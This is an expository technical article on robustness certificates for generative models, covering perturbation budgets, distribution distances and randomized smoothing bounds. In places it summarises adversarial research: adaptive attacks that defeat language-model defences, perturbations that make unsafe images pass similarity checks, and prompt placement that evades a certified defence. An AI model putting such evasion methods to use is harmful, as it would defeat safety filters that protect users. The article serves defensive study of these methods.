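# Certifying how far input perturbations can shift a generative model's output distribution

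## What would a certificate for a generative model promise?

A generative model is a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces new text, images or sound. Most generate their outputs partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The input determines only how probable each possible answer is, and these probabilities form the model's output distribution. Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning that proves limits on how much a model's behaviour can change when someone slightly alters its input. Researchers developed it for classifiers, which pick one label from a short list, and some are now trying to extend it to models that generate text.

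Suppose a parent photographs a medicine bottle, types "How much of this can I give a six-year-old?" and gets a paragraph in reply. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how a model that can do this is usually built. Encoders turn the photograph and the question into lists of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists, and a decoder writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole paragraph is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 100 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible paragraphs, far too many to list with their probabilities.

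If we ask such a model about a photograph once, and then about a slightly altered copy, the two replies may differ by chance even when the alteration had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain this problem in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They instead collect many replies to each version and test whether the two distributions differ. This is a sound way to examine one alteration, but a certificate has to cover every alteration of a given size, including those nobody has thought of.

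### The changes a guarantee covers

A guarantee has to limit the size of the input changes it covers, because a photograph of a different bottle should produce a different answer. The set of changed inputs it covers is called the perturbation budget. For images, researchers usually treat the picture as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and limit the distance between the original list and the changed one. An ℓ∞ budget limits how far any single value may move. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. An ℓ₂ budget limits the straight-line distance between the two lists, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 allows one value to move by half its range, or all 150,528 values to move by a third of a brightness step. Moving every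 value by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 12, so the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable.

Tokens are discrete, so changes to text are measured by counting edits. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two token sequences differ, and allows at most d replacements. This leaves out insertions, since one extra token shifts all those after it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses edit distance, which covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, 2026) set a joint budget for text and images, allowing up to d token edits plus an ℓ₂-bounded change to the image.

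All of these budgets are narrow. Most exclude a sticker across the bottle's label or a thorough rewording of the question. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within such a distance necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that people who attack language models almost always allow themselves any input, because a harmful answer is harmful no matter what prompted it. A certificate for small changes does not cover attacks with unrestricted inputs.

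A budget of this kind applies to each input separately. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, ask a different question: how far can a model's overall accuracy fall when the whole population of inputs shifts, for instance because the light changes? They limit the average size of the change across the population, so any one photograph may change a great deal. Their guarantee concerns the average too, and tells the parent with the medicine bottle nothing about this particular reply. (The word "distribution" in their title refers to inputs. The output distribution of a model is another matter.)

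### Proof and testing

A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every input within the perturbation budget. Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence, and defences that relied on it have often been broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that had been presented without proofs at one leading conference. They broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits that each defence's designers had specified. They noted that a defender must show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of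 most of the 12 had found success rates near zero.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes how attacks give upper bounds on a classifier's true safe distance, while certificates give lower bounds. If an attack changes the label at an ℓ₂ distance of 2, the safe distance is below 2. If a certificate holds up to a distance of 0.5, called the certified radius, the safe distance is at least 0.5. The true value may lie anywhere between the two, so an input that fails to get a certificate may still be robust. Finding the exact value is NP-complete for common kinds of network, which in practice rules it out for large ones, so most methods compute a looser bound.

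A bound that is too loose is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. "The probability of a harmful reply is at most 1" is a vacuous bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Samples from a well-behaved model usually contain no harmful replies, and the lower bound on the probability of harm is then zero, which holds for any model.

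Certificates can also depend on conditions that an attacker can break. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) discusses one defence whose proof requires the hostile text to be a single block of limited length at the end of the prompt. If the attacker puts the text elsewhere, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the attack, so the outcome depends on what the unprotected model does.

### What is supposed to stay the same

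A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within the radius. If the system can't guarantee this, it abstains. When a generative model writes a paragraph about medicine, "the same" could mean several things, and published certificates differ in which meaning they cover.

The easiest properties to certify have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a reply is harmful or whether it refuses to give a dose. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model, an oracle classifier, to label each reply "harmful" or "harmless", and they certify the majority label. Delattre and colleagues also certify a yes-or-no output, but theirs comes from a safety filter that classifies image and text together, and their guarantee does not involve any generated text.

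One can also certify a single reply that represents the many the model might have given. Seferis and colleagues group replies that mean the same thing and return one from the largest group. The promise is then that the same meaning will still have the largest group after any input perturbation within the certified limit.

The most demanding certificate applies to the whole output distribution. It limits the distance between the distributions before and after the input changes, and so covers every property at once. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.05, the probabilities of a refusal, of a dose above 10 ml and of a reply in French each change by at most five percentage points.

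The converse is false. Suppose the model always replies "I can't advise on doses" to the original photograph, and always replies "Please ask a pharmacist before giving this" after a change too small to see. The oracle classifier counts both replies as refusals, so the probability of refusal is 1 before and after the change, and a certificate for refusal holds. Yet the two output distributions have no texts in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. The certificate is valid, but it covers only refusal and gives no information about whether parents are told to ask a pharmacist.

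Certifying only a representative answer leaves a similar gap. The most common meaning can remain the most common while its share of the replies drops from 90% to 51%, and the other 49% can be anything. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measures separately whether a decision survives a small change of input and how far the token probabilities move, since the probabilities can shift substantially without changing the decision.

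The strongest certificate may not suit everyone. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical replies, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Under total variation distance these are unrelated outcomes, even though a doctor would consider them the same answer. How much this matters depends on which distance the certificate bounds.

### Why classifier guarantees do not carry over

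Wang and colleagues note that most methods for certifying robustness on text assume classification-style outputs. Seferis and colleagues consider reusing such methods by treating every possible text as its own label, but reject the idea because the number of labels would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. Another problem is that their kind of certificate requires one label to win a clear majority of the model's answers to many noisy copies of the photograph. If a thousand noisy copies produce a thousand differently worded replies that all mean 5 ml, each reply gets one vote and the method has to abstain. The problem is even worse for image generators, since two generated pictures almost never agree in every pixel.

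Turning off the randomness does not help. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so each input leads to exactly one text with probability 1. Suppose the model gives the opening word "Give" a probability of 0.501 and "Children" 0.499, and a faint change to the photograph reverses the two numbers. If the model samples, the probability of each opening word shifts by only 0.002. Under greedy decoding, the same change makes the text begin with the other word, so the total variation distance rises from 0 to 1. A bound on total variation below 1 can therefore hold for a greedy model only if the text stays identical for every perturbation within the budget.

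Sorting replies with an oracle classifier avoids the counting problem, but the certificate then proves only that the oracle's classification stays the same, so its value depends on how reliable the oracle is. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition and that the language models usually used to judge it make mistakes and can themselves be attacked.

### Certain and merely confident

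Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic from probabilistic verification. Deterministic verification never certifies an input that an attacker can break. Probabilistic verification may do so, with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Someone who checks a thousand inputs at that setting should expect at most about one false certificate. These errors can occur because some methods estimate a probability by sampling, and a sample can be unrepresentative.

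The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which turns a count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. If the model refuses in all of 1,000 sampled replies, its true refusal probability is at least 99.6%, with 95% confidence. The 95% accounts for chance in the sampling and doesn't depend on an attacker's skill.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. They explore part of the tree of possible replies and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. This sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however little of the tree they explore. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling always gave a lower bound of zero, while the tree search usually gave a positive one, though often below one in a million. Both calculations apply to a single fixed prompt, and extending them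 to all neighbouring prompts requires a further argument.

### Where the bounds come from

Randomized smoothing provides that argument by adding random noise to the input. With enough noise, two nearly identical photographs become hard to tell apart, so nothing computed from the noisy versions can differ much between them. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which includes the added noise, and not to the original model.

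Lipschitz methods use the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying a limit on the change in the photograph by that factor gives a limit on the change in the network's output. Kumar and colleagues note that the factor becomes extremely large for deep networks, and the resulting limit may then be too loose to rule out any output.

Interval methods pass the whole set of permitted photographs through the network at once. At every layer they compute the lowest and highest value that each number could take, and the certificate holds if even the worst combination of final values is acceptable. Li and colleagues reported in their survey that, for classifiers, interval and Lipschitz methods had scaled to thumbnail-sized pictures and smoothing to full-sized photographs.

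No published method yet covers the whole path from the parent's photograph and question to the finished paragraph. Jain and colleagues find that certification is best suited to individual perception components, such as the image encoder, and that certifying fusion, token-by-token decoding and instruction-following from end to end "remains challenging". A proof that the encoder's output barely changes does not establish what the decoder will write. Seferis and colleagues extend certification to the reply, but only for changes to the image, and leave character and word edits to future work. Even the older and simpler problem of keeping a classifier's label fixed under small pixel changes is still largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues.

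## Which distance between output distributions should be bounded?

A certificate for a whole output distribution has to state how far that distribution can move, and there are many ways to measure that distance. The choice matters because two distributions can grow ever closer by one measure while staying as far apart as possible by another. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten measures and gives examples of this.

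The medicine bottle can serve as a small worked example. Suppose the model has only three possible replies, with these probabilities before and after a faint change to the photograph:

| Reply | Before (Q) | After (P) |
|---|---|---|
| "Give 5 ml" | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Give one teaspoon" | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| "Give 50 ml" | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A teaspoon holds 5 ml, so the first two replies mean the same thing. The third is a tenfold overdose.

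### Differences and ratios

Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any one event, can be written in two ways:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the example, the total variation distance is ½ (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.10. This means that no event's probability has changed by more than ten percentage points, and the average of any score between 0 and 1 has changed by at most 0.10. It also means, as Gibbs and Su explain, that the "before" and "after" replies can be drawn jointly so that they differ only 10% of the time. (Some authors define the distance to be twice as large.) Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, call a randomized classifier robust if a chosen distance between its output distributions stays below ε for every permitted change of input. They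 prove that if the distance is total variation, an attacker can raise the classifier's error rate by at most ε.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

This gives 0.054 for the example. Swapping P and Q gives 0.037, because KL is not symmetric. A KL value does not directly limit how much an event's probability can change, but Pinsker's inequality, 2·TV² ≤ KL, gives the limit TV ≤ √(KL/2). In the example, that limit is 0.16, while the true TV is 0.10. KL is useful because it adds up over independent parts and, in a suitable form, over successive steps, which suits answers that a model writes token by token.

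KL also depends on how concentrated the moved probability is, whereas total variation measures only how much has moved. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten outcomes with the uniform one. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others; the second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both are at total variation 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences are 1.075 and 0.693.

Rényi divergence has a dial, the order α, that controls how much large ratios count:

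D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · ln Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) over all replies x. In the example, the divergence is 0.054 at order 1, 0.17 at order 2 and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 at infinite order. It rises because higher orders give more weight to the overdose reply, which has become five times as likely.

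Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can influence a published result, also uses these measures. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) describes a max-divergence bound of ε as a "bad outcomes" guarantee, meaning that the probability of any set of outputs considered bad can change by at most a factor of e^ε when one person's record changes. A certificate that bounds max-divergence gives the same guarantee for a changed photograph instead of a changed database.

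### Rare harms

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A certificate that limits total variation to 0.05 still allows the probability of harm to rise from 0.0001 to 0.0501, about 500-fold. The bound is valid and quite tight for common events, but it is close to useless for an event this rare.

Ratio-based measures do better. To find how much better, sort all replies into "harmful" and "harmless". By the data-processing inequality, sorting cannot push the two distributions further apart, so the two-category distributions must obey the same bound. One can then solve for the largest probability of harm that the bound allows:

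| Bound of 0.05 on | Most harmful replies per 10,000 after the change |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 501 |
| KL divergence | 129 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 24 |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 2.4 |
| Max-divergence | 1.05 |

A bound of 0.05 on max-divergence is much harder to prove than the same bound on KL, which it implies because Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. Surprisingly, the KL bound limits the rare harm about four times as well as the total variation bound does (compare the first two rows), even though it lets total variation reach as much as 0.16 by Pinsker's inequality. Converting a KL bound to a total variation bound with Pinsker's inequality loses this advantage.

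Mironov's convenient formula for converting a Rényi divergence bound into a probability bound is also loose. For any set of outputs S, it gives P(S) ≤ (e^ε · Q(S))^((α−1)/α). At order 2, this allows 103 harmful replies per 10,000, while the exact calculation allows 24.

Max-divergence also has drawbacks. It is infinite whenever a change in the input makes an impossible reply possible, however unlikely that reply remains. Many decoders keep only the most likely tokens at each step and set the probability of the rest to zero, and two photographs can easily lead a decoder to keep different tokens. Gaussian noise, the usual choice for smoothing images, does not by itself guarantee a finite max-divergence either.

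A common compromise adds a remainder δ to the bound, giving P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ. With ε = 0 this is a total variation bound of δ, so the remainder has the same weakness for rare harms. The bound protects against a one-in-10,000 harm only if δ is well below 0.0001. Mironov points out that δ can also represent very different failures, from a slightly weaker guarantee to no guarantee at all in a small share of cases.

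The direction of the divergence also matters. In the example, the largest ratio of "before" to "after" is 0.60/0.50, which gives a max-divergence of 0.18. This small value does not usefully limit the probability of the overdose reply, which increased. A certificate against new harm has to bound "after" relative to "before", or bound the divergence in both directions.

### Taking similarity into account

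Total variation, KL and related divergences treat a paraphrase as an unrelated outcome because they depend only on the outputs' probabilities. In the example, 0.06 of the total variation of 0.10 comes from probability shifting from one correct wording to another.

Wasserstein-1 distance corrects this, provided someone first supplies a distance d between single replies. Say that the two correct replies are 0.1 apart and that each is at distance 1 from the overdose. Now treat the distributions as piles of sand and ask for the cheapest way to reshape Q into P:

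W₁(P, Q) = min over all joint draws (X, Y) of the average of d(X, Y)

The best plan moves 0.06 of probability from "5 ml" to "one teaspoon", a distance of 0.1, and 0.04 from "5 ml" to "50 ml", a distance of 1. The total is 0.06 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.046, and most of it now comes from the overdose.

The same quantity has a second definition, known as the dual form:

W₁(P, Q) = max over scores f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)

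The maximum is over smooth scores, meaning any score f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all pairs of replies x and y. A danger score of 0 for "5 ml", 0.1 for "one teaspoon" and 1 for "50 ml" meets this condition, and its average rises by exactly 0.046. The dual form implies that the average of any smooth score has moved by at most W₁, so a small W₁ guarantees a small change.

Gibbs and Su prove that W₁ is at most the total variation (TV) times the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two outputs. If the set of outputs is finite, W₁ is also at least TV times the smallest distance between two different outputs. In the example, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.01, and W₁ is 0.046. For text of limited length, if d counts token edits, two different texts are at least one edit apart, so the lower bound implies that TV is at most W₁. For replies of up to 100 tokens, W₁ can be up to 100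 times TV.

If the distance between different replies can be arbitrarily small, a small W₁ no longer limits how much an event's probability can change. Every reply could shift by a tiny amount and cross the line between acceptable and harmful. An event is a score that jumps from 0 to 1, and it is not smooth when that jump falls between two neighbouring replies. W₁ also doesn't solve the rare-event problem, because it is an average. Raising the probability of a harm at distance 1 from 0.0001 to 0.0501 adds only 0.05 to W₁.

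*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) puts W₁ and total variation in one family. Each distance in the family is the largest gap between a score's averages under the two distributions, over some class of allowed scores. Total variation allows every score within fixed limits, while W₁ allows only scores that change at a limited rate as the output changes. The paper also proves that total variation is the only non-trivial member of this family that also belongs to the family built from probability ratios, which includes KL.

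A third member is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that says how alike two outputs are, and admits the scores that one can build from the kernel within a fixed size limit, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out formally. In practice MMD needs only average similarities:

MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

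The meaning of an MMD value depends on the kernel. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing AI providers through the tools their models choose, uses a kernel that is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of squared differences in answer frequency, which gives an MMD of 0.12 in the medicine example. A kernel that assigns the two correct replies a similarity of 0.9 lowers this to 0.07. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a kernel that compares texts position by position. This kernel worked well for detecting altered language models, although it misses some differences between distributions.

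MMD gives a weak guarantee for free-form text. With a kernel that equals 1 when two replies are identical and 0 otherwise, the probability of any single reply can change by at most the MMD, but the bound for an event made up of m different replies is √m times as large. The event "the answer is harmful" includes so many possible texts that this bound is vacuous.

### Choosing a distance between single replies

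W₁ is only as meaningful as the underlying distance d. For text, the simplest candidate is edit distance, which can be computed exactly and quickly. But in the medicine example, it treats a tenfold change in dose as smaller than a change in wording. "Give 5 ml" and "Give 50 ml" differ by one character, while "Give one teaspoon", which is the same dose as "Give 5 ml", replaces two of the three words.

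Comparing texts by their embeddings is meant to come closer to comparing their meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, with 1 meaning the same direction. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight scored the sentence as more similar to its negation than to a good paraphrase, in one case by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth scored the two equally. But on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged very similar, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation in 77% of cases on average.

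Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains that such mistakes are common because embedding similarity closely follows wording. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In one test, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence beginning with "Administer" scored 0.9608. Frias also audited a deployed safety check meant to flag rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It flagged none of 56 such rewrites, and its scores were among the least informative for changed quantities, the error in "Give 50 ml".

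A small certified bound on W₁ can allow replies to reverse their meaning. If the distance between replies is one minus cosine similarity and a perturbation turns every "withhold" reply into the "administer" reply, W₁ is about 0.04, while total variation is 1, the maximum.

Better embeddings may help. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the test sets were small, and the repairs Frias tried fell to about chance on separately written examples. A proof that relies on an embedding distance would need that distance to be more reliable than these results show.

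For images, distances between pixels have a similar weakness, since shifting a picture slightly sideways changes almost every pixel. Perceptual distances instead compare how a neural network represents the images. The best known, LPIPS, adds up weighted squared differences between the internal activations that two images produce in a network trained on pictures. It matches human judgement better than pixel distances do, but it is vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three images for which every human judge had picked the same one of two distorted versions as closer to the original. Where LPIPS had agreed with the judges, changes too faint to see reversed its ranking in 78% or 88% of cases, depending on the underlying network, compared with 24% for plain pixel distance.

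Those attacks increased the measured distance between an image and an altered copy that still looked the same, an error that makes a certificate look worse than it should. The opposite error, in which the metric places images close together that people find very different, is the dangerous one. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, produced it by slightly altering unsafe images so that a similarity search would match them with safe ones. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, detection accuracy dropped below 40% for the existing metrics they tested. Their own metric, trained on attacked images, still had 75% accuracy.

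That figure comes from attacks, so it is not a certificate. *LipSim* (2023) certifies the perceptual distance itself, using a network that cannot stretch distances between inputs. One version agreed with human choices 83% of the time on unaltered images. It could certify 65% of cases for the smallest perturbation tested and 21% for the largest.

Mixed output needs a distance that covers both text and images, such as the weighted sum d = w₁·(text distance) + w₂·(image distance). The weights depend on a judgement about how many changed words are as bad as a changed diagram, and they cannot be derived mathematically. A joint distance can detect changes that separate certificates for text and image miss. Suppose half the replies pair "safe" with a green tick and half pair "unsafe" with a red cross, and a perturbation swaps the symbols. The distributions of texts and images are each unchanged,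 but every reply now pairs its text with the wrong symbol.

Scores for how well an image fits a text also have trouble with negation, so they may not offer a way around the weights. *NegT2IBench* (2026) measured how well six similarity and reward scores ranked generated images, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They reached 20 to 49 for prompts that required something to be present, but ranged from −22 to 21 for prompts that required something to be absent.

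### What proofs need from the distance

A proof needs the distance to have some structure, even if it doesn't match human judgement. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies outputs such as images under a distance of the user's choice, and lists the properties its proof uses. The distance should be symmetric. If it isn't, one can use the larger of the distances in the two directions, or their sum. It should also satisfy the triangle inequality, because the proof compares two outputs through a third that is near both. An approximate version is enough: d(a, c) ≤ γ·(d(a, b) + d(b, c)) for some constant γ.

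The constant γ makes the final bound looser. Squared distances have γ = 2, and so does LPIPS, because it is a weighted sum of squares. Kumar and Goldstein estimate a radius from samples, and their bound is three times that radius under an ordinary metric and ten times that radius under LPIPS.

One minus cosine similarity also violates the exact triangle inequality, and Croce and colleagues note that taking its square root fixes this. The "withhold" and "administer" sentences are 0.04 apart before the square root and 0.20 after it, so a bound means little without the exact formula for d.

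The proofs still hold if different outputs have a distance of zero, and it is often desirable to set the distance between perfect paraphrases to zero. A W₁ of zero then means that the distribution of meanings is unchanged, even though the wording may have changed.

Among the measures on whole distributions, total variation and W₁ (when the underlying distance is a metric) obey the triangle inequality, so two successive shifts of 0.05 total at most 0.10. KL does not, so two small KL bounds cannot simply be added to cover a change made in two stages.

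### Measuring shift by sampling

Anyone who can query a model can estimate how far a changed prompt shifts its replies. Rauba and colleagues sample replies to the original and changed prompts, then compute cosine similarities among the original replies and between the original and changed replies. They measure how much these two sets of similarities differ using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. They then shuffle the replies between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

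In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a medical question. GPT-4's answers shifted significantly with "comedian" but not with "doctor", while the reverse was true for Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model. Such results are useful for comparing models, but Rauba and colleagues report that they depend on the embedding, so the test may miss differences that the embedding doesn't capture. The effect size reflects how easily the two sets of similarities can be told apart, so even a trivial rewording can produce a large effect if it is consistent.

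Testing for statistical significance has a related problem, because a test with enough samples will always detect a real difference, whether or not it matters. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 replies to each version, the estimated probability of "Yes" was 0.870 without the full stops and 0.948 with them. Acharyya and colleagues propose that the user list prompts that ought to be equivalent. Their test then flags a new prompt only if its answers differ by more than a set margin from the answers to every sampled prompt on the list.

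Testing cannot prove that a bound holds, because nobody can try every input. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each pixel value, and so as many as 17^150,528 versions of a 224 by 224 photograph. Testing can also miss a shift in the inputs it does cover. If the rate of harmful replies rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain no harmful ones 37% of the time.

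Sampling can refute a certificate, though. If the perturbation budget allowed adding two full stops, the Fisher example would rule out a total variation bound of 0.05, because the probability of one event changed by about 0.08.

| Purpose | Distance to bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the change in probability of any fairly common event | Total variation | Rare harms can multiply; paraphrases count as full changes |
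| Stop a rare harm from multiplying | Max-divergence of "after" relative to "before", or Rényi divergence of high order | Max-divergence is infinite if any new reply becomes possible |
| Add up shifts over many generation steps | KL or Rényi divergence | Needs conversion before it limits events, and some conversions are loose |
| Limit the change in average quality or danger, with paraphrases counted as close | Wasserstein-1 | Depends on the distance between single replies, which may rate a reversal as tiny |
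| Detect a shift from samples | MMD | Depends on the kernel; gives little protection for events that cover many texts |

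## What does adding noise to the input guarantee about the output distribution?

Randomized smoothing can limit several of these distances at once. Suppose a program adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each of the 150,528 colour values in the photograph of the medicine bottle. The generator, called the base model, then receives the noisy photograph and the parent's question, and replies as usual. The smoothed model is this whole procedure, including the noise. An attacker may change the photograph by an ℓ₂ distance of at most ε before the program adds the noise.

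Adding noise makes the original photograph harder to tell from the changed one. We can calculate exactly how much harder, and this limits how far the distribution of the model's replies can shift. The only assumption is that the model receives nothing about the photograph except the noisy version.

### The bound for one event

If an event, such as "the reply recommends an overdose", has probability p when the smoothed model gets the original photograph, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the largest probability it could have after the attack. The lemma is a 1933 theorem on the best way to tell two distributions apart. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it to prove a guarantee for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their proof allows the model to be "any deterministic or random function", so it also works for a generator.

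Start by asking how much more likely each noisy photograph z becomes when the attacker replaces the original x with x + δ. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

density of z after / density of z before = exp(r·t − r²/2), with r = ε/σ and t = δ·(z − x)/(εσ)

Here t is the component of the noise along the attacker's change, in units of σ. The other components cancel, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. t follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for the original photograph and r for the changed one.

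This also explains why heavy noise hides only small changes. At σ = 0.5, the noise has an ℓ₂ length of about 194, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only about 0.5. An attacker's change of length 0.5 is therefore about as large as the noise component that could hide it.

The next step is to find the generator for which the attack does the most damage, among those that recommend an overdose with probability p before the attack. The attack multiplies the probability of each noisy photograph z by exp(r·t − r²/2), which grows with t. The worst generator therefore recommends an overdose whenever t exceeds some threshold and never below it. Any other generator with the same p recommends some of its overdoses at lower values of t, where the attack multiplies the probability by a smaller factor.

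Write Φ(u) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below u, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. To spend exactly p, the threshold must be −Φ⁻¹(p). After the attack, t has mean r and exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r). For every generator, then,

probability after ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

Applying this to the opposite event shows that the probability is also at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

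Suppose that ε and σ are both 0.5 and that the smoothed model recommends an overdose once in 10,000 replies. Φ⁻¹(0.0001) is −3.72, adding ε/σ = 1 gives −2.72, and Φ(−2.72) is 0.0033. The attacker can therefore raise the rate to at most 33 in 10,000. With the same ε and σ, an event's probability can rise from 50% to at most 84%.

The same formula limits the average of any score between 0 and 1, because the proof still works when each noisy input contributes a fraction instead of exactly 0 or 1. If doctors would rate the smoothed model's replies at 0.80 on average, the attack cannot push that average below 0.44.

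### Cohen's radius for labels

A smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. If that label has probability p, it remains the majority label as long as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) exceeds one half, which means that

ε < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.5, a label with probability 0.9 has a radius of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 has a radius of 1.16. When there are many labels, they also use an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, and the radius becomes (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

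In practice nobody knows p exactly, so their procedure estimates a lower bound on it from many noisy copies of the input. The resulting certificate applies to the label that would win a vote over an unlimited number of copies. They point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can still bring the vote close to a tie, and a system that counts a limited number of votes may then abstain.

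The event bound involves no vote, so it avoids the problem that led Seferis and colleagues to use an oracle classifier. It applies equally to sets of paragraphs, pictures or recordings.

### All events at once

To limit total variation distance, find the event whose probability could rise the most. Setting u = Φ⁻¹(p), the rise is Φ(u + r) − Φ(u). This is largest when the interval from u to u + r sits in the middle of the bell curve, at u = −r/2. The result is

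TV ≤ 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

KL and Rényi divergence take one more step. First calculate them for the two distributions of noisy photographs. The logarithm of the density ratio is r·t − r²/2, and t averages r after the attack, so the KL divergence is r² − r²/2 = r²/2. For a Rényi divergence of order α, the average of exp(α(r·t − r²/2)) over the original noise is exp((α² − α)r²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves αr²/2. By the data-processing inequality, turning noisy photographs into replies cannot increase either quantity, so the replies obey

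KL ≤ ε²/(2σ²) and D_α ≤ α·ε²/(2σ²)

Pinot and colleagues (2021) derive the total variation and Rényi bounds. Their introduction and theorem statement give the Rényi bound with σ instead of σ², but the proof has the correct σ². The version with σ cannot be right because it would give different answers for the same picture depending on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. At ε = σ = 0.5, it gives half the correct value.

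These three bounds depend only on ε and σ, so computing them requires no samples and no knowledge of the model. They are the same whatever the length or format of the output. The table shows their values for σ = 0.5, with KL in nats (natural logarithms).

| Size of the change, ε | TV at most | KL at most | A 1-in-10,000 event rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.00016 |
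| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.00064 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.043 |
| 12.2 | 1.00 | 296 | 1.00 |

A total variation bound of 0.05 holds only for very small perturbations. With ε = 0.063, an attacker can move a single colour value by 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The same bound for ε = 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of 4, four times the full range from black to white.

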